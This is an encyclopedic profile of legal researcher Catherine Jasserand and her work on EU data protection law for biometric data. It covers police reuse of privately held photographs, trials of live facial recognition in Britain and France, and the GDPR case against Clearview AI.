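# Catherine Jasserand: legal career and research on biometric data, policing and facial recognition

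## Legal training, first research posts and the concepts behind the later work

Catherine Jasserand, who has also published as Catherine Jasserand-Breeman, is a French-trained lawyer who researches European Union law on biometric data. These are personal data that a computer derives from someone's face, fingerprints, voice or other bodily and behavioural traits, and that can be used to recognise that person. Most of her work concerns what protects people when the police use such data. She studied this in her doctoral thesis at the University of Groningen, which she defended in 2019, and then in DATAFACE, a project on facial recognition in public spaces at KU Leuven in Belgium. According to her profile page at the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam, she now works as an independent senior researcher and remains affiliated with KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law.

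### Education and work before 2014

Jasserand earned a master's degree in European law at the Université Panthéon-Sorbonne in Paris and a postgraduate law degree (LL.M.) in intellectual property and new technology law at the University of California, Berkeley. She qualified as a lawyer in both France and New York. Her University of Groningen staff page also lists work at the European Parliament, at the European Central Bank and in the private sector. Her first research post was at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), where she worked on intellectual property and media law from 2010 to 2013.

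That work dealt with internet and copyright law rather than biometrics. IViR's list of her publications, *Jasserand, C.A*, includes titles on duties of care on the internet, Creative Commons licences for design and the French anti-piracy authority HADOPI. Several deal with when a website is liable for what its users upload, which French courts had not settled. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 shielded a hosting provider, a company that stores other people's material, unless it knew that the material was illegal and failed to act promptly. A publisher, which controls its content, bore full civil liability. Video platforms and auction sites fitted neither description well, since they stored what users uploaded but also sold advertising around it. French judges had classed Google and Tiscali as publishers and Dailymotion as a host, and they treated advertising income as decisive in some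 cases and irrelevant in others.

Two French senators, Laurent Béteille and Richard Yung, proposed a third category, the "service publisher", for sites that profit from the material they host. These sites would have had to monitor that material. Jasserand (2011), in *Discussions around a new online intermediary liability regime*, found the duty vague because a service publisher would owe only its best efforts, and the senators had not specified which technical measures would prove them. The weightier objection was that France could not act alone, because the existing categories came from an EU directive that the EU would have to revise first. The senators planned to leave the new category out of their draft law.

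Under the directive, a host had to take down illegal material after a complaint. Lower French courts began to require that the host also keep the same material from reappearing, a rule known as "notice and stay down". In *YouTube guilty but not liable for late removal of infringing material* (2012), a note on a Paris judgment of May 2012, Jasserand pointed out that the legislation contained no such monitoring duty. Six weeks after that judgment, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, overruled the lower courts, as Jasserand reported in *Hosting providers' liability* (2013).

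Jasserand and Hugenholtz (2012) wrote a longer study, *Using Copyright to Promote Access to Public Sector Information*, for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. It compared how France, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States treat the reports, statistics and databases that public bodies produce. US federal government works have no copyright in the United States, while British Crown copyright covers all government works, including statutes. The study distinguishes three models: a state can place everything in the public domain, exempt only official texts from copyright and license the rest openly, or keep copyright in everything and permit reuse through open licences or waivers. Jasserand and Hugenholtz concluded that copyright matters less than freedom of information law, because a reuse policy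 achieves little where citizens have no right to obtain the documents.

The study treated access and reuse separately, because a right to read a document does not include a right to republish it. It left out data protection law, which Jasserand and Hugenholtz considered an obstacle to access rather than reuse. By contrast, Jasserand's later doctoral research at Groningen examined whether data protection law allows the police to reuse personal data that a company already holds.

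### How facial recognition works

The legal arguments depend on how a facial recognition system processes a face. Jasserand (2025) sets out the steps in *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement*, a lecture to a summer school on cybercrime and forensic computing. For example, a camera might film the crowd in a railway station. Software finds a traveller's face in the frame, improves the quality of the picture and extracts the features that distinguish this face from others. It turns those features into a template, a mathematical representation of them. The system then compares the template with one or more that it already holds.

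The stored templates are created at enrolment, when the system captures a face and records it for future comparison. In her doctoral thesis, *Reprocessing of Biometric Data for Law Enforcement Purposes*, Jasserand-Breeman (2019) distinguishes the sample, which is the captured image, from the template, which keeps only the information used for recognition. At Clearview AI, a US company whose customers search for faces in its database, each template consists of 512 data points, according to a complaint by the privacy organisation NOYB. Researchers have partly reconstructed fingerprint images from fingerprint templates, although specialists long believed that nobody could turn a template back into an image. For that reason, Jasserand-Breeman rejects the view that these templates are anonymous and fall outside data protection law.

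Comparing two images yields a degree of similarity. Light, angle and age change the image, so two pictures of the same person are never identical. The operator therefore has to set a threshold above which the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold makes the system match more strangers by mistake, and raising it makes the system miss more of the people it should find.

The consequences of a mistaken match depend on the task. Verification is a one-to-one comparison to check whether a person is who they claim to be. For example, a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport picture. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022), a British report that calls for new legislation on biometrics, includes a case study of verification in school lunch queues. Identification is a one-to-many comparison to check whether a person matches anyone in a database. Police use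 it to find the name of a suspect on video or to look for wanted people in a crowd. They can run the search live, as people pass the camera, or later on recorded footage.

At the same error rate, searching a large database produces more false matches than a one-to-one check. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10,000 comparisons. An impostor at a one-to-one check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. If the police search for one face among 100,000 strangers, they can expect about ten false matches.

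Other programs estimate a person's age or sex from the face, or try to infer emotions from facial expressions. In the lecture, Jasserand reserves the term "facial recognition" for verification and identification.

### Why EU law has two sets of rules

The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. Under Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, anyone who processes personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. Someone counts as identifiable if they can be singled out from a group, even if their name is unknown.

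Two European Union laws of 27 April 2016 turn the right into detailed rules. The *General Data Protection Regulation*, or GDPR, applies to companies, schools, hospitals and most public bodies. Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies to the police and criminal justice authorities. Jasserand calls it the "police" Directive in the thesis.

The division is older than either law. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 did not extend to policing, and a patchwork of instruments covered cooperation between police forces and between criminal courts. The Lisbon Treaty gave the EU a single legal basis for data protection across both fields, but the governments that negotiated it added a declaration that police and judicial cooperation might need specific rules because of the nature of the work. A shop can tell its customers what it does with their data and let them refuse,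 but a detective who had to warn a suspect before opening a file would struggle to investigate. The two laws also differ in form. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while each state has to write a directive into its own legislation, so the rules for police can vary between countries.

The applicable law depends on who processes the data and for what purpose. The Law Enforcement Directive applies only if a competent authority, such as the police, processes the data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties. A supermarket that uses facial recognition against shoplifters has a similar aim but is not normally a competent authority, so it must follow the GDPR. The GDPR also applies when a police force scans its employees' fingerprints to open office doors, because it is then acting as an employer.

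Parts of the GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced that the member states' governments had agreed on a position on a package that would simplify the EU's rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data as they enter negotiations on the final text.

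### Sensitive data and purpose limitation

The two laws define biometric data in the same terms, with four elements. The data must be personal data, result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Because of the second element, a photograph on a social network or a frame from a security camera remains ordinary personal data until somebody processes it for facial recognition. The transformed image and the template are both biometric data. PANELFIT, a project that produced guidelines on data protection for researchers, makes the same distinction, based on recital 51 in the GDPR's preamble.

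Biometric data used to identify a person uniquely are sensitive data, termed a "special category" in the two laws. The same group includes data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's summary *GDPR Article 9*. The exceptions include the person's explicit consent, the protection of vital interests, a substantial public interest, and data that the person has manifestly made public.

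Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive allows the police to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by EU or national law, protect somebody's vital interests, or concern data that the person has manifestly made public. Consent is not a separate ground, since people who deal with the police are seldom in a position to refuse.

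Purpose limitation applies to all personal data. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new use is compatible, it must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and which safeguards are in place. A gym that opens its doors by fingerprint could probably use the entry records to trace a faulty lock, but could not sell the fingerprints to an insurer on the same grounds. An incompatible use can still be allowed if the person consents, or if it is based on legislation that is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as preventing crime.

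Lawyers use the term "function creep" for a database gradually acquiring uses that weren't announced at the start. Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, was first used to determine which member state should examine an asylum application. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, criticised proposals to give police access to it in 2009 and 2012. Jasserand-Breeman recounts that one of its concerns was that the fingerprints belonged to people not suspected of a crime. Privately held data can also acquire new uses. A bank that recognises its customers by voice collects their recordings under the GDPR, but if detectives obtain those recordings for a criminal investigation, the Law Enforcement Directive governs how they use them.

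## Doctoral research at Groningen, 2014–2019: police reuse of privately held biometric data

Jasserand joined the University of Groningen in 2014 and wrote her doctoral thesis there as a member of STeP, a research group on security, technology and privacy. Jeanne Mifsud Bonnici and Laurence Gormley supervised the thesis. INGRESS, an EU project to develop new fingerprint sensors, funded it. Jasserand defended the thesis on 11 July 2019.

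Jasserand-Breeman began the research under the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Halfway through, the EU adopted the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, so she turned to interpreting provisions that were still untested. Four of the seven chapters first appeared as journal articles. Chapter 2, on the difference between "biometrics" and "biometric data", appeared in *International Data Privacy Law*. The *European Data Protection Law Review* published chapter 3, on the legal definition of biometric data, in 2016 and chapter 5, on purpose limitation, in 2018. Chapter 4, on police access to company data, appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review* in February 2018.

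The engineers in INGRESS influenced Jasserand's legal argument. They pointed her to research on reconstructing fingerprints from templates, and discussions with them helped her distinguish the engineering meaning of "identification", a one-to-many search, from its meaning in data protection law, singling a person out from a group. She also worked with speech engineers. The Flemish research database researchportal.be lists *Preserving Privacy in Speaker and Speech Characterization* (2019) among her publications. The paper reviews ways to protect voice recordings, which can reveal a speaker's health as well as their identity.

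### From an uploaded photograph to a police template

The thesis is about the safeguards that EU data protection law gives to people whose biometric data a private party collected and the police later use. The police can also collect such data themselves or request them from public databases, such as those for border control. Jasserand-Breeman chose private parties because the amount of biometric data they held was growing fast. Google had built a research database of more than 500 million pictures of over 10 million people. Microsoft reported more than 25,000 requests from law enforcement authorities worldwide in the first half of 2016. Companies' transparency reports on such requests do not specify what content they handed over, so it was an assumption that the police were obtaining photographs and voice recordings to run biometric searches on them.

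Suppose a woman uploads a holiday photograph to a social network, and detectives later want to check whether she is the person in a video of a robbery. The GDPR applies to the network, and the photograph is ordinary personal data unless the network runs facial recognition on it.

The detectives then ask for the photograph and the network sends it. The GDPR governs the sending, because the company is disclosing data. It is less clear whether the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive applies when the detectives open the file. Neither law lists "access" among its examples of processing, and the word can describe either the company's disclosure or the detectives' consultation. In Jasserand-Breeman's view, the purpose determines which law applies, so the Directive applies once the police consult the data for a criminal investigation. However, the link between the two laws appears only in recital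 19 of the GDPR, and recitals are not legally binding.

Finally, police software turns the photograph into a template and compares it with the face in the video. The Directive, including its strict-necessity test for sensitive data, clearly applies to this step. No biometric data exist in the example until this point. The network handed over an ordinary photograph, so the stricter rules for biometric data did not apply to the transfer.

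### The dispute over "unique identification"

In her thesis, Jasserand first finds that the legal definition of biometric data is unclear. The definition appears in Article 4(14) of the GDPR and Article 3(13) of the Directive. (The thesis cites the latter as Article 3(14), which actually defines health data.) Neither law explains "unique identification", a phrase that also determines whether biometric data are sensitive.

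If the phrase has the engineers' meaning, it covers only one-to-many searches. A fingerprint reader that checks an employee's finger against the template on their own card would then not be processing sensitive data, and the GDPR's prohibition would not apply to the employer. Recital 51 of the GDPR gives this reading some support, because it refers to "unique identification or authentication" as if these were alternatives, and "authentication" is a common word for verification.

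Jasserand-Breeman instead reads "unique identification" as a threshold, meaning that the data must single a person out with the highest degree of certainty, whichever type of comparison the system makes. The definition covers data that "allow or confirm" unique identification. These verbs fit one-to-many searches and one-to-one checks respectively, so both must be forms of unique identification. Biometric data are also a category of personal data, which suggests that "identification" should have its usual meaning in data protection law. This reading is stronger because it rests on the binding article, while the alternative relies on a recital.

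The 2016 article accepted that if biometric data must relate to a person who has actually been identified, the template of a passer-by who matches nobody on a watch list is personal data but not biometric data in the legal sense. This is awkward, because the camera scanned that person in the same way as everyone else. The word "unique" is also scientifically doubtful, since nobody has proved that no two people share a fingerprint.

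The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has since addressed both points in its guidelines on police use of facial recognition, finalised in 2023. The guidelines treat both verification and identification as processing of sensitive data, as Jasserand had argued. But they refer to biometric data about an "identified or identifiable" person, which would include the unmatched passer-by. The guidelines are not binding on courts.

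Jasserand-Breeman also criticised the decision to make sensitivity depend on purpose. Genetic data always count as sensitive, while biometric data do so only when used for a particular purpose, although researchers can now infer from two faces whether people are related. Els Kindt, a specialist in biometric law at KU Leuven, criticised the definition itself in *Having yes, using no?* (2018). Because the definition requires specific technical processing, an organisation can collect and store a large database of facial images without holding biometric data. Kindt argued that the risk begins with storage, because anyone who controls the database can run recognition software on it later.

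Jasserand's reading does not answer this objection, because it extends the stricter rules to verification but not to the social network's stored photographs. Covering those photographs would require a change in the law. For the narrower problem of verification, the thesis cites the example of Australia's Privacy Act, whose definition of sensitive information names both automated verification and biometric identification.

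### Purpose limitation between the two laws

Jasserand-Breeman's second finding was that the principle of purpose limitation had no clear role when data pass from the GDPR to the Directive. The principle is part of the Charter right to data protection and should restrict changes of purpose like the one in the example, where the woman shared her photograph with friends and the police use it to investigate a robbery.

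Article 4(2) of the Directive lets the police use data for a law enforcement purpose other than the one "for which the personal data are collected", on two conditions. EU or national law must authorise them to process the data for the new purpose, and the processing must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. For example, detectives who took a suspect's fingerprints in a burglary case may compare them with prints from a later fraud if both conditions hold.

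The text does not specify whether the original collection must also have had a law enforcement purpose. If it must, Article 4(2) covers the burglary and the fraud but not the holiday photograph. Receiving the photograph would then count as "initial" processing by the police, as if they had collected it themselves, and the woman's original purpose would no longer matter. If the original purpose can be anything, the police are carrying out "further" processing and must meet both conditions. Jasserand argued for this second interpretation in the 2018 article, but she called it bold and doubted that it would prevail, so she expected the member states to diverge.

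The drafting history shows that the legislators knew of the problem. A draft of the Directive that the civil liberties organisation Statewatch leaked in late 2011 set detailed rules for police access to data collected for other purposes. It limited who could have access, required reasonable grounds and a written request citing a legal basis, and suggested that a judge might review requests in advance. The European Commission left these rules out of its official proposal in January 2012. The European Parliament tried to restore an article on the subject in 2014, but only one national delegation in the Council supported it. The Commission objected that the article could cause confusion and conflict with agreements that give foreign authorities access to passenger and banking data. Jasserand-Breeman found the appeal to these agreements unconvincing because they were themselves controversial.

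This history shows that the omission was probably deliberate, which supports Jasserand's criticism of the Directive. But it also weakens her interpretation of Article 4(2), because a court may hesitate to read into the text a safeguard that the legislators had rejected.

The two interpretations differ less in practice than they first appear to, because even initial processing is lawful under Article 8 of the Directive only if it is necessary for a police task and has a basis in law. Jasserand's interpretation would add an explicit proportionality test and require the police to justify the change of purpose itself. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took a similar approach in a 2018 practical guide for police, which stated that police access to privately held data must comply with purpose limitation.

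The Court of Justice of the European Union has since interpreted Article 4(2) in *VS* (2022), a Bulgarian case. It held that when prosecutors use data gathered to investigate an offence in order to prosecute someone for it, they change the purpose for which the data are used. They must therefore meet the conditions of Article 4(2) even within a single criminal case. Because the authorities had originally collected the data for law enforcement, the Court did not have to decide how the article applies to data from a company.

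### Police access tested against the case law

For the third finding, Jasserand needed a standard for assessing the Directive. No judgment dealt with police requests for a company's ordinary customer data, so she used two judgments on telephone and internet records. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that required telecommunications companies to store records of everyone's communications for possible police use. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it applied similar reasoning to national laws in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

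The judgments set conditions for access as well as storage. Legislation must set objective criteria for police access, which as a general rule is limited to the data of people suspected of involvement in serious crime. A court or an independent authority must review each request beforehand, except in urgent cases. The police must also notify the people concerned as soon as doing so can no longer harm the investigation.

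Jasserand-Breeman found that the Directive fell short on all three points, with no specific criteria for access to privately held data, no requirement of prior review and no express duty to notify. The last omission matters most to the individual, because the woman whose photograph the police compared with the robbery video cannot challenge the search or ask for an error to be corrected if she never learns that the search took place.

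The comparison with telecommunications data is limited because the social network kept the photograph for the woman, who wanted to display it, not because a law required the company to keep records on the whole population. Jasserand replied that the Court had examined access separately from storage, so its conditions for access could apply elsewhere. But in *Tele2 Sverige* the Court had brought access within EU law because companies were storing the data for the police, so the two issues were not wholly separate. She also conceded that prior review would be required only for requests with serious consequences, such as surveillance before there is an offence or a suspect.

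In 2018, Paul De Hert and Juraj Sajfert disputed her reading of the duty to notify, writing that Article 13(2)(d) of the Directive already includes one. Article 13(1) obliges the police to "make available" general information, for example about the purposes of the processing. Article 13(2)(d) adds that they must give further information in specific cases where necessary, particularly if they collected the data without the person's knowledge. Jasserand-Breeman answered that De Hert and Sajfert had not explained how this includes a duty to notify. Article 13(2)(d) does not mention notification or set a time for it, so a member state could leave the duty out of its legislation. Article 13(3), which permits states to delay, restrict or omit the information, supports her caution.

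The two sides differed less on what the law should require. Jasserand wanted courts to interpret Article 13 in light of *Tele2 Sverige* and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. That case law had dealt with notification after secret surveillance since *Klass v Germany* in 1978. *Tele2 Sverige* came eight months after the Directive, but the legislators could have drawn on the older cases.

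The Court of Justice largely adopted this approach in *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024). After customs officers found cannabis in a parcel, Austrian police seized a suspect's phone and tried to unlock it without permission from a judge or prosecutor and without telling the suspect. The Court held that the Directive applied even to the failed attempt. National legislation must define the relevant offences precisely enough and, except in urgent cases, require a court or independent authority to approve access in advance. The Court also held that the authorities must tell the person the grounds for the authorisation once doing so no longer endangers their work, relying on Article 13 and the right to a judicial remedy in Article 54.

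In *Landeck*, the Court therefore derived safeguards very like those Jasserand had found missing from the Directive, read together with the Charter. De Hert and Sajfert were right that Article 13 could support a duty to inform, although it took a judgment to make that duty clear. The ruling does not settle how far these safeguards apply to the holiday photograph. The Court insisted on prior review because a phone can expose almost all of its owner's private life. A single picture from a social network reveals far less, but a request for thousands of pictures to build a searchable database would be much closer to *Landeck*.

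### Impact assessments and proposed remedies

The fourth finding is that two tools in the new laws can reduce the risks but cannot close the gaps. Data protection by design requires an organisation to build safeguards, such as encryption, into its systems and procedures from the start. Jasserand-Breeman pointed out that engineers cannot translate every principle into software. A program can block a detective who lacks a password, but it can hardly determine whether a new purpose justifies using an old photograph.

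The other tool is the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of a planned use of data and the measures against them. An organisation must do one when the processing is likely to put individuals at high risk. According to the European Data Protection Board, processing biometric data meets this test only if it serves to identify people uniquely and has some further risk factor, such as a large scale or systematic monitoring. Police reuse of company data will often qualify, because the police combine databases and obtain the data from someone other than the person concerned.

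An assessment would require the police to set out how they plan to handle the data, which partly makes up for the Directive's weak transparency rules. The woman in the example would still not learn from it that detectives had searched for her face. Jasserand-Breeman concluded that an assessment can recommend a procedure for notifying people but cannot replace the notification.

She proposed two main remedies. The European Data Protection Board could issue guidance on the definition of biometric data and on the passage of data between the two laws, which would help the biometric industry but would not be binding. National courts could also refer questions to the Court of Justice, which would give more certainty but would be slow and might need "the zeal of an activist citizen". Both predictions have held up fairly well. The Board's facial recognition guidelines clarified the status of verification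 but are not binding, and *Landeck*, which began with a challenge by the phone's owner, reached the Court in 2021 and took three years to decide.

Doctoral candidates in the Netherlands often attach a list of short propositions to their thesis, which they must be ready to defend. Jasserand-Breeman listed seven. In one, she asks legislators to understand technological practices before they regulate them, which sums up the complaint about "unique identification". In another, she writes that the new data protection framework "is already outdated", little more than a year after the GDPR took effect. In the last, she writes "I still don't want to be defined by the cells of my body" in reply to the claim that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear.

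The Directive's wording on these points has not changed. Article 62 requires the Commission to evaluate the Directive every four years. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)364* (2022) reproduces material from the first evaluation, and the second was due in May 2026. It is still for the legislators or the Court of Justice to decide whether Article 4(2) applies to data that a company collected under the GDPR.

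## Facial recognition research at KU Leuven, 2020–2023: public trials and scraped photographs

Jasserand moved to KU Leuven in September 2020 to study the use of facial recognition cameras in the street. These cameras scan everyone who passes, and hardly any of those people are suspects. Her thesis had dealt with photographs that the police request from a company, often because they already have a suspect in mind.

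### The DATAFACE project

The European Union funded the work through a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, which helps researchers continue their careers abroad. The fellowship was worth 267,480 euros, according to the University of Groningen's *DATAFACE*. Jasserand joined the Centre for IT and IP Law, where Els Kindt led the Biometric Law Lab and supervised the project. Kindt had criticised the EU's definition of biometric data in 2018. The plan included a secondment to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology to work with computer scientists, according to the University of Groningen's *Marie Skłodowska Curie Individual Fellowship awarded to Catherine Jasserand-Breeman* (2020).

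Jasserand wanted to identify the risks that facial recognition in public spaces poses to privacy and data protection, and to find out whether a legitimate and proportionate use could be defined. She compared developments in France, the United Kingdom, the United States and, to a limited extent, China. She did not cover identity verification or the effects on other fundamental rights, according to *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, Biometric Update's account of the project's final workshop.

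She found a trend towards more biometric surveillance in every country studied, although the evidence is uneven. British police had resumed their experiments with facial recognition without new legislation. Some American cities had restricted the technology and then relaxed the rules, which never bound federal agencies. France is a weaker example because its plans for the 2024 Olympics excluded facial recognition, although they relied on other software to analyse camera footage.

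Jasserand held the workshop online on 8 June 2023 with the European Association for Biometrics. Kiran Raja, a computer scientist at the Norwegian university, described the state of the technology, and legal scholars compared the rules in Europe and the United States. The association's programme, *Final Workshop of the DATAFACE Project* (2023), did not yet list a confirmed speaker for the session on China.

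### Police and city trials in Britain and France

British police experiments gave Jasserand the idea for the project. South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017 at the Champions League final in Cardiff, where 2,297 of the 2,470 reported matches were wrong. For a typical deployment, officers drew up a watch list of 400 to 800 people and parked a camera van in a busy place. Software compared every passing face with the list, and an officer checked each reported match before anyone approached the person. The force almost immediately deleted the templates of people who matched nobody on the list. The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials in London between 2016 and 2019, two of them at the Notting Hill Carnival.

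No British statute specifically authorised the technology. South Wales Police relied on their general common-law power to prevent and detect crime, subject to data protection legislation and a code of practice on surveillance cameras. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the trial after passing the cameras once while shopping and once at a protest. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal in 2020.

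In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the appeal judges Etherton, Sharp and Singh (2020) found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to send the van. The force had written a data protection impact assessment, but had wrongly assumed in it that the trial did not infringe the right to private life. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

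Bridges did not win on every point, as the judges considered the trial proportionate, Local Government Lawyer reported. They reasoned that the effect on him was negligible, and that the number of other people affected did not make it more serious. The police could therefore resume once they had written better rules.

Nice relied on consent instead. In February 2019 it tested software from the Israeli company AnyVision at one entrance to its carnival. The scenarios included finding a child lost in the crowd and locating a "person of interest". According to Dubedout's *Safe City Project in Nice* (2020), the city could not realistically obtain consent from the whole carnival crowd, so it had the system search for fifty volunteers who had provided photographs. Staff informed visitors at the test entrance and gave coloured bracelets to those who agreed to take part.

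*Safe City Project in Nice* reports that city officials declared the test a success because the algorithm had recognised all fifty volunteers and could tell identical twins apart. The mayor, Christian Estrosi, claimed that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, had authorised it. Nice Premium reported that the CNIL publicly corrected him, confirming only that it had received a letter from the city dated 1 February. When the city later submitted its results, the CNIL replied that they did not contain enough information to judge how well the system worked.

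The CNIL accepted voluntary trials like this one but opposed facial recognition at the gates of two high schools in Nice and Marseille, according to Biometric Update's *French regulator clarifies facial recognition position*. In February 2020 the administrative court in Marseille annulled the regional government's decision to test the technology at the schools, partly because pupils are under their school's authority and cannot freely consent.

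### Jasserand's chapter on experiments

In *Experiments with facial recognition technologies in public spaces* (2023), Jasserand used the French and British trials to assess whether data protection law is enough to regulate such experiments. She found gaps in the law and suggested tools for testing in a more controlled way.

The trial in Nice could rely on consent because the volunteers were willing to be found. A fugitive would not volunteer, so this legal basis would not work for the police use that the trial was meant to imitate. According to Dubedout, the database also contained pictures of missing people, wanted people and people banned from an area. If these were real people, the volunteers' consent did not cover them. Lequesne Roth (2021), a law professor at Université Côte d'Azur who studied the case for an EU partnership on urban security, considered explicit consent a fragile basis.

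Police trials must meet the Law Enforcement Directive's strict-necessity test from the first scan, and the Directive has no separate conditions for experiments. Necessity is hard to show in advance because a force often runs a trial to find out whether the system works. The South Wales trial was also a real police operation that led to arrests.

Data protection law also does not require a trial to produce useful knowledge. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, examined trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice and argued that organisers should specify a test's purpose and success criteria in advance, and should distinguish the software's accuracy from its practical benefit to the police. By this standard, the Nice result is weak evidence, because a system with a very low match threshold would also find all fifty volunteers while wrongly matching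 many strangers.

The tools Jasserand suggests include data protection impact assessments, experimental legislation and regulatory sandboxes. The South Wales case shows that a police force can complete an assessment badly, and that it may take a lawsuit to expose the mistake.

Experimental legislation permits something temporarily, and parliament then decides whether to keep it. Baichère (2019), a member of the French National Assembly, had called for such a framework in a parliamentary briefing, partly so that France would not depend on large technology companies. Such a law would provide the legal basis that consent cannot. In 2021, for example, the CNIL warned a French football club that no law allowed it to use facial recognition to spot banned supporters at its stadium. The University of Groningen lists blog posts by Jasserand on the club and on smart cameras at the Paris Olympics.

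The Olympics also illustrate the main objection to temporary laws. In 2023, France passed an experimental law allowing software that detects events such as crowd surges and abandoned luggage. The law was due to expire in March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software's performance varied widely, but the government still supported an extension.

In a regulatory sandbox, an organisation tests a system under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act was still a proposal when Jasserand wrote the chapter. The final Act provides for sandboxes and allows some tests outside them. According to Yeung and Li, organisations need prior approval of their testing plan to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but the Act leaves it to the European Commission to specify what the plan must contain. The police still need a legal basis for scanning passers-by, even in a supervised test.

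In 2024 the chapter won one of nine main awards in an annual competition run by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. Reviewers and judges from its advisory board choose papers that they expect policymakers to find useful, according to the forum's *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2023* (2024). Wang reported in *AI Audits, Equity Awareness in Data Privacy Methods, and Facial Recognition Technologies* that Jasserand discussed the trials and the AI Act at an online event for the winners on 1 March.

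### EDRi's call for a ban

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of 44 civil society organisations, wanted to end the trials altogether. In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, a paper for the network, Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with facial recognition or similar technologies in public spaces, a figure Jasserand cites in her chapter. Three of them (Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) were outside the EU.

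EDRi called on member states to halt all biometric processing in public spaces that could amount to mass surveillance, abandon any legislation that would permit it, and disclose what they had already deployed or planned. EDRi also wanted the Commission to stop funding such processing and, if necessary, take governments to court. The proposed ban would not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, and clear laws could still allow targeted identity checks.

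Jakubowska and Naranjo argued that a system that scans everyone treats everyone as a suspect. People who know a camera can identify them may stay away from a demonstration, and police are likely to use the technology most against groups they already watch closely. More accurate software would not remove these objections, because it would track people more effectively. The appeal judges in Bridges' case, by contrast, had assessed the effect on one man and declined to multiply it by the number of people scanned.

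EDRi and Jasserand disagree about whether evidence from trials should influence the decision. Experimental legislation is based on the assumption that parliament may permit the technology if a test goes well. EDRi argues that a good result would not make mass scanning lawful, and that the authorities could later use the equipment installed for the test for other purposes. The extension of the French Olympics experiment supports the second concern. But undecided legislators need reliable information on error rates and benefits, which the early trials rarely provided.

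Some of the dispute is about what the technology achieves. SHARE Foundation's *Beyond the Face* (2024), a book highly critical of biometric surveillance, reports finding no examples of the technology keeping people safe or contributing to justice. This is hard to reconcile with the later report by London's Metropolitan Police of more than 900 arrests after live facial recognition alerts in the year to September 2025, although arrest figures do not show how many of these people officers would have found anyway.

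At the final workshop, Jasserand accepted one of EDRi's central premises, that live facial recognition inevitably involves mass surveillance because it processes the data of everyone in view. Searching footage afterwards requires constant recording. She treated the acceptability of such surveillance as a legal, social and ethical question, and criticised the EU for failing to show that the technology was necessary.

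### Clearview AI and the limits of enforcement

Clearview AI's customers can search for almost anyone whose photograph is online, whereas a police watch list covers a limited number of people. The company's software copies pictures of faces from websites, along with details such as the page address, and turns the faces into templates. A police officer uploads a picture, enters a case number and the type of crime, and receives similar faces with links to their sources. According to Jasserand's seminar presentation *Facial Recognition in the Wild* (2021), the database contained more than 10 billion images by October 2021.

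The GDPR applies to a company with no office in the EU, such as Clearview, if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. The Hamburg data protection authority rejected the view that Clearview only runs a search engine and follows nobody, because the company archives pictures over time and links them to accounts and web pages, so that a search produces something like a profile. Italy's regulator had also found signs that Clearview planned to offer its service in the EU. Jasserand agreed that the GDPR applies in a two-part blog post, which Biometric Update's *Researcher explores Clearview facial recognition, GDPR allegations and enforcement* summarised.

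The company then needed a legal ground for collecting the photographs. It had not asked for consent and relied on its "legitimate interests", which requires balancing those interests against people's rights. Jasserand found this unconvincing because the interest was purely commercial and people who post a picture do not expect it to end up in a police search tool.

Clearview also argued that the pictures were public. Jasserand read the GDPR's exception for data "manifestly made public" narrowly, as requiring that the person disclosed the data voluntarily and could expect the later use. Many pictures online were posted by someone other than the person shown. In the blog post, she argued more simply that because Clearview had collected the photographs illegally, there was no need to ask whether it could lawfully turn them into biometric data.

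Jasserand was much less confident about enforcement. A European regulator can fine Clearview, but it needs help from an American court to collect the money. No federal statute governs the recognition of foreign judgments in general, so state law applies, and it requires a judgment to be final, conclusive and enforceable. The European decisions were still interim or open to appeal. A court could also refuse on public policy grounds.

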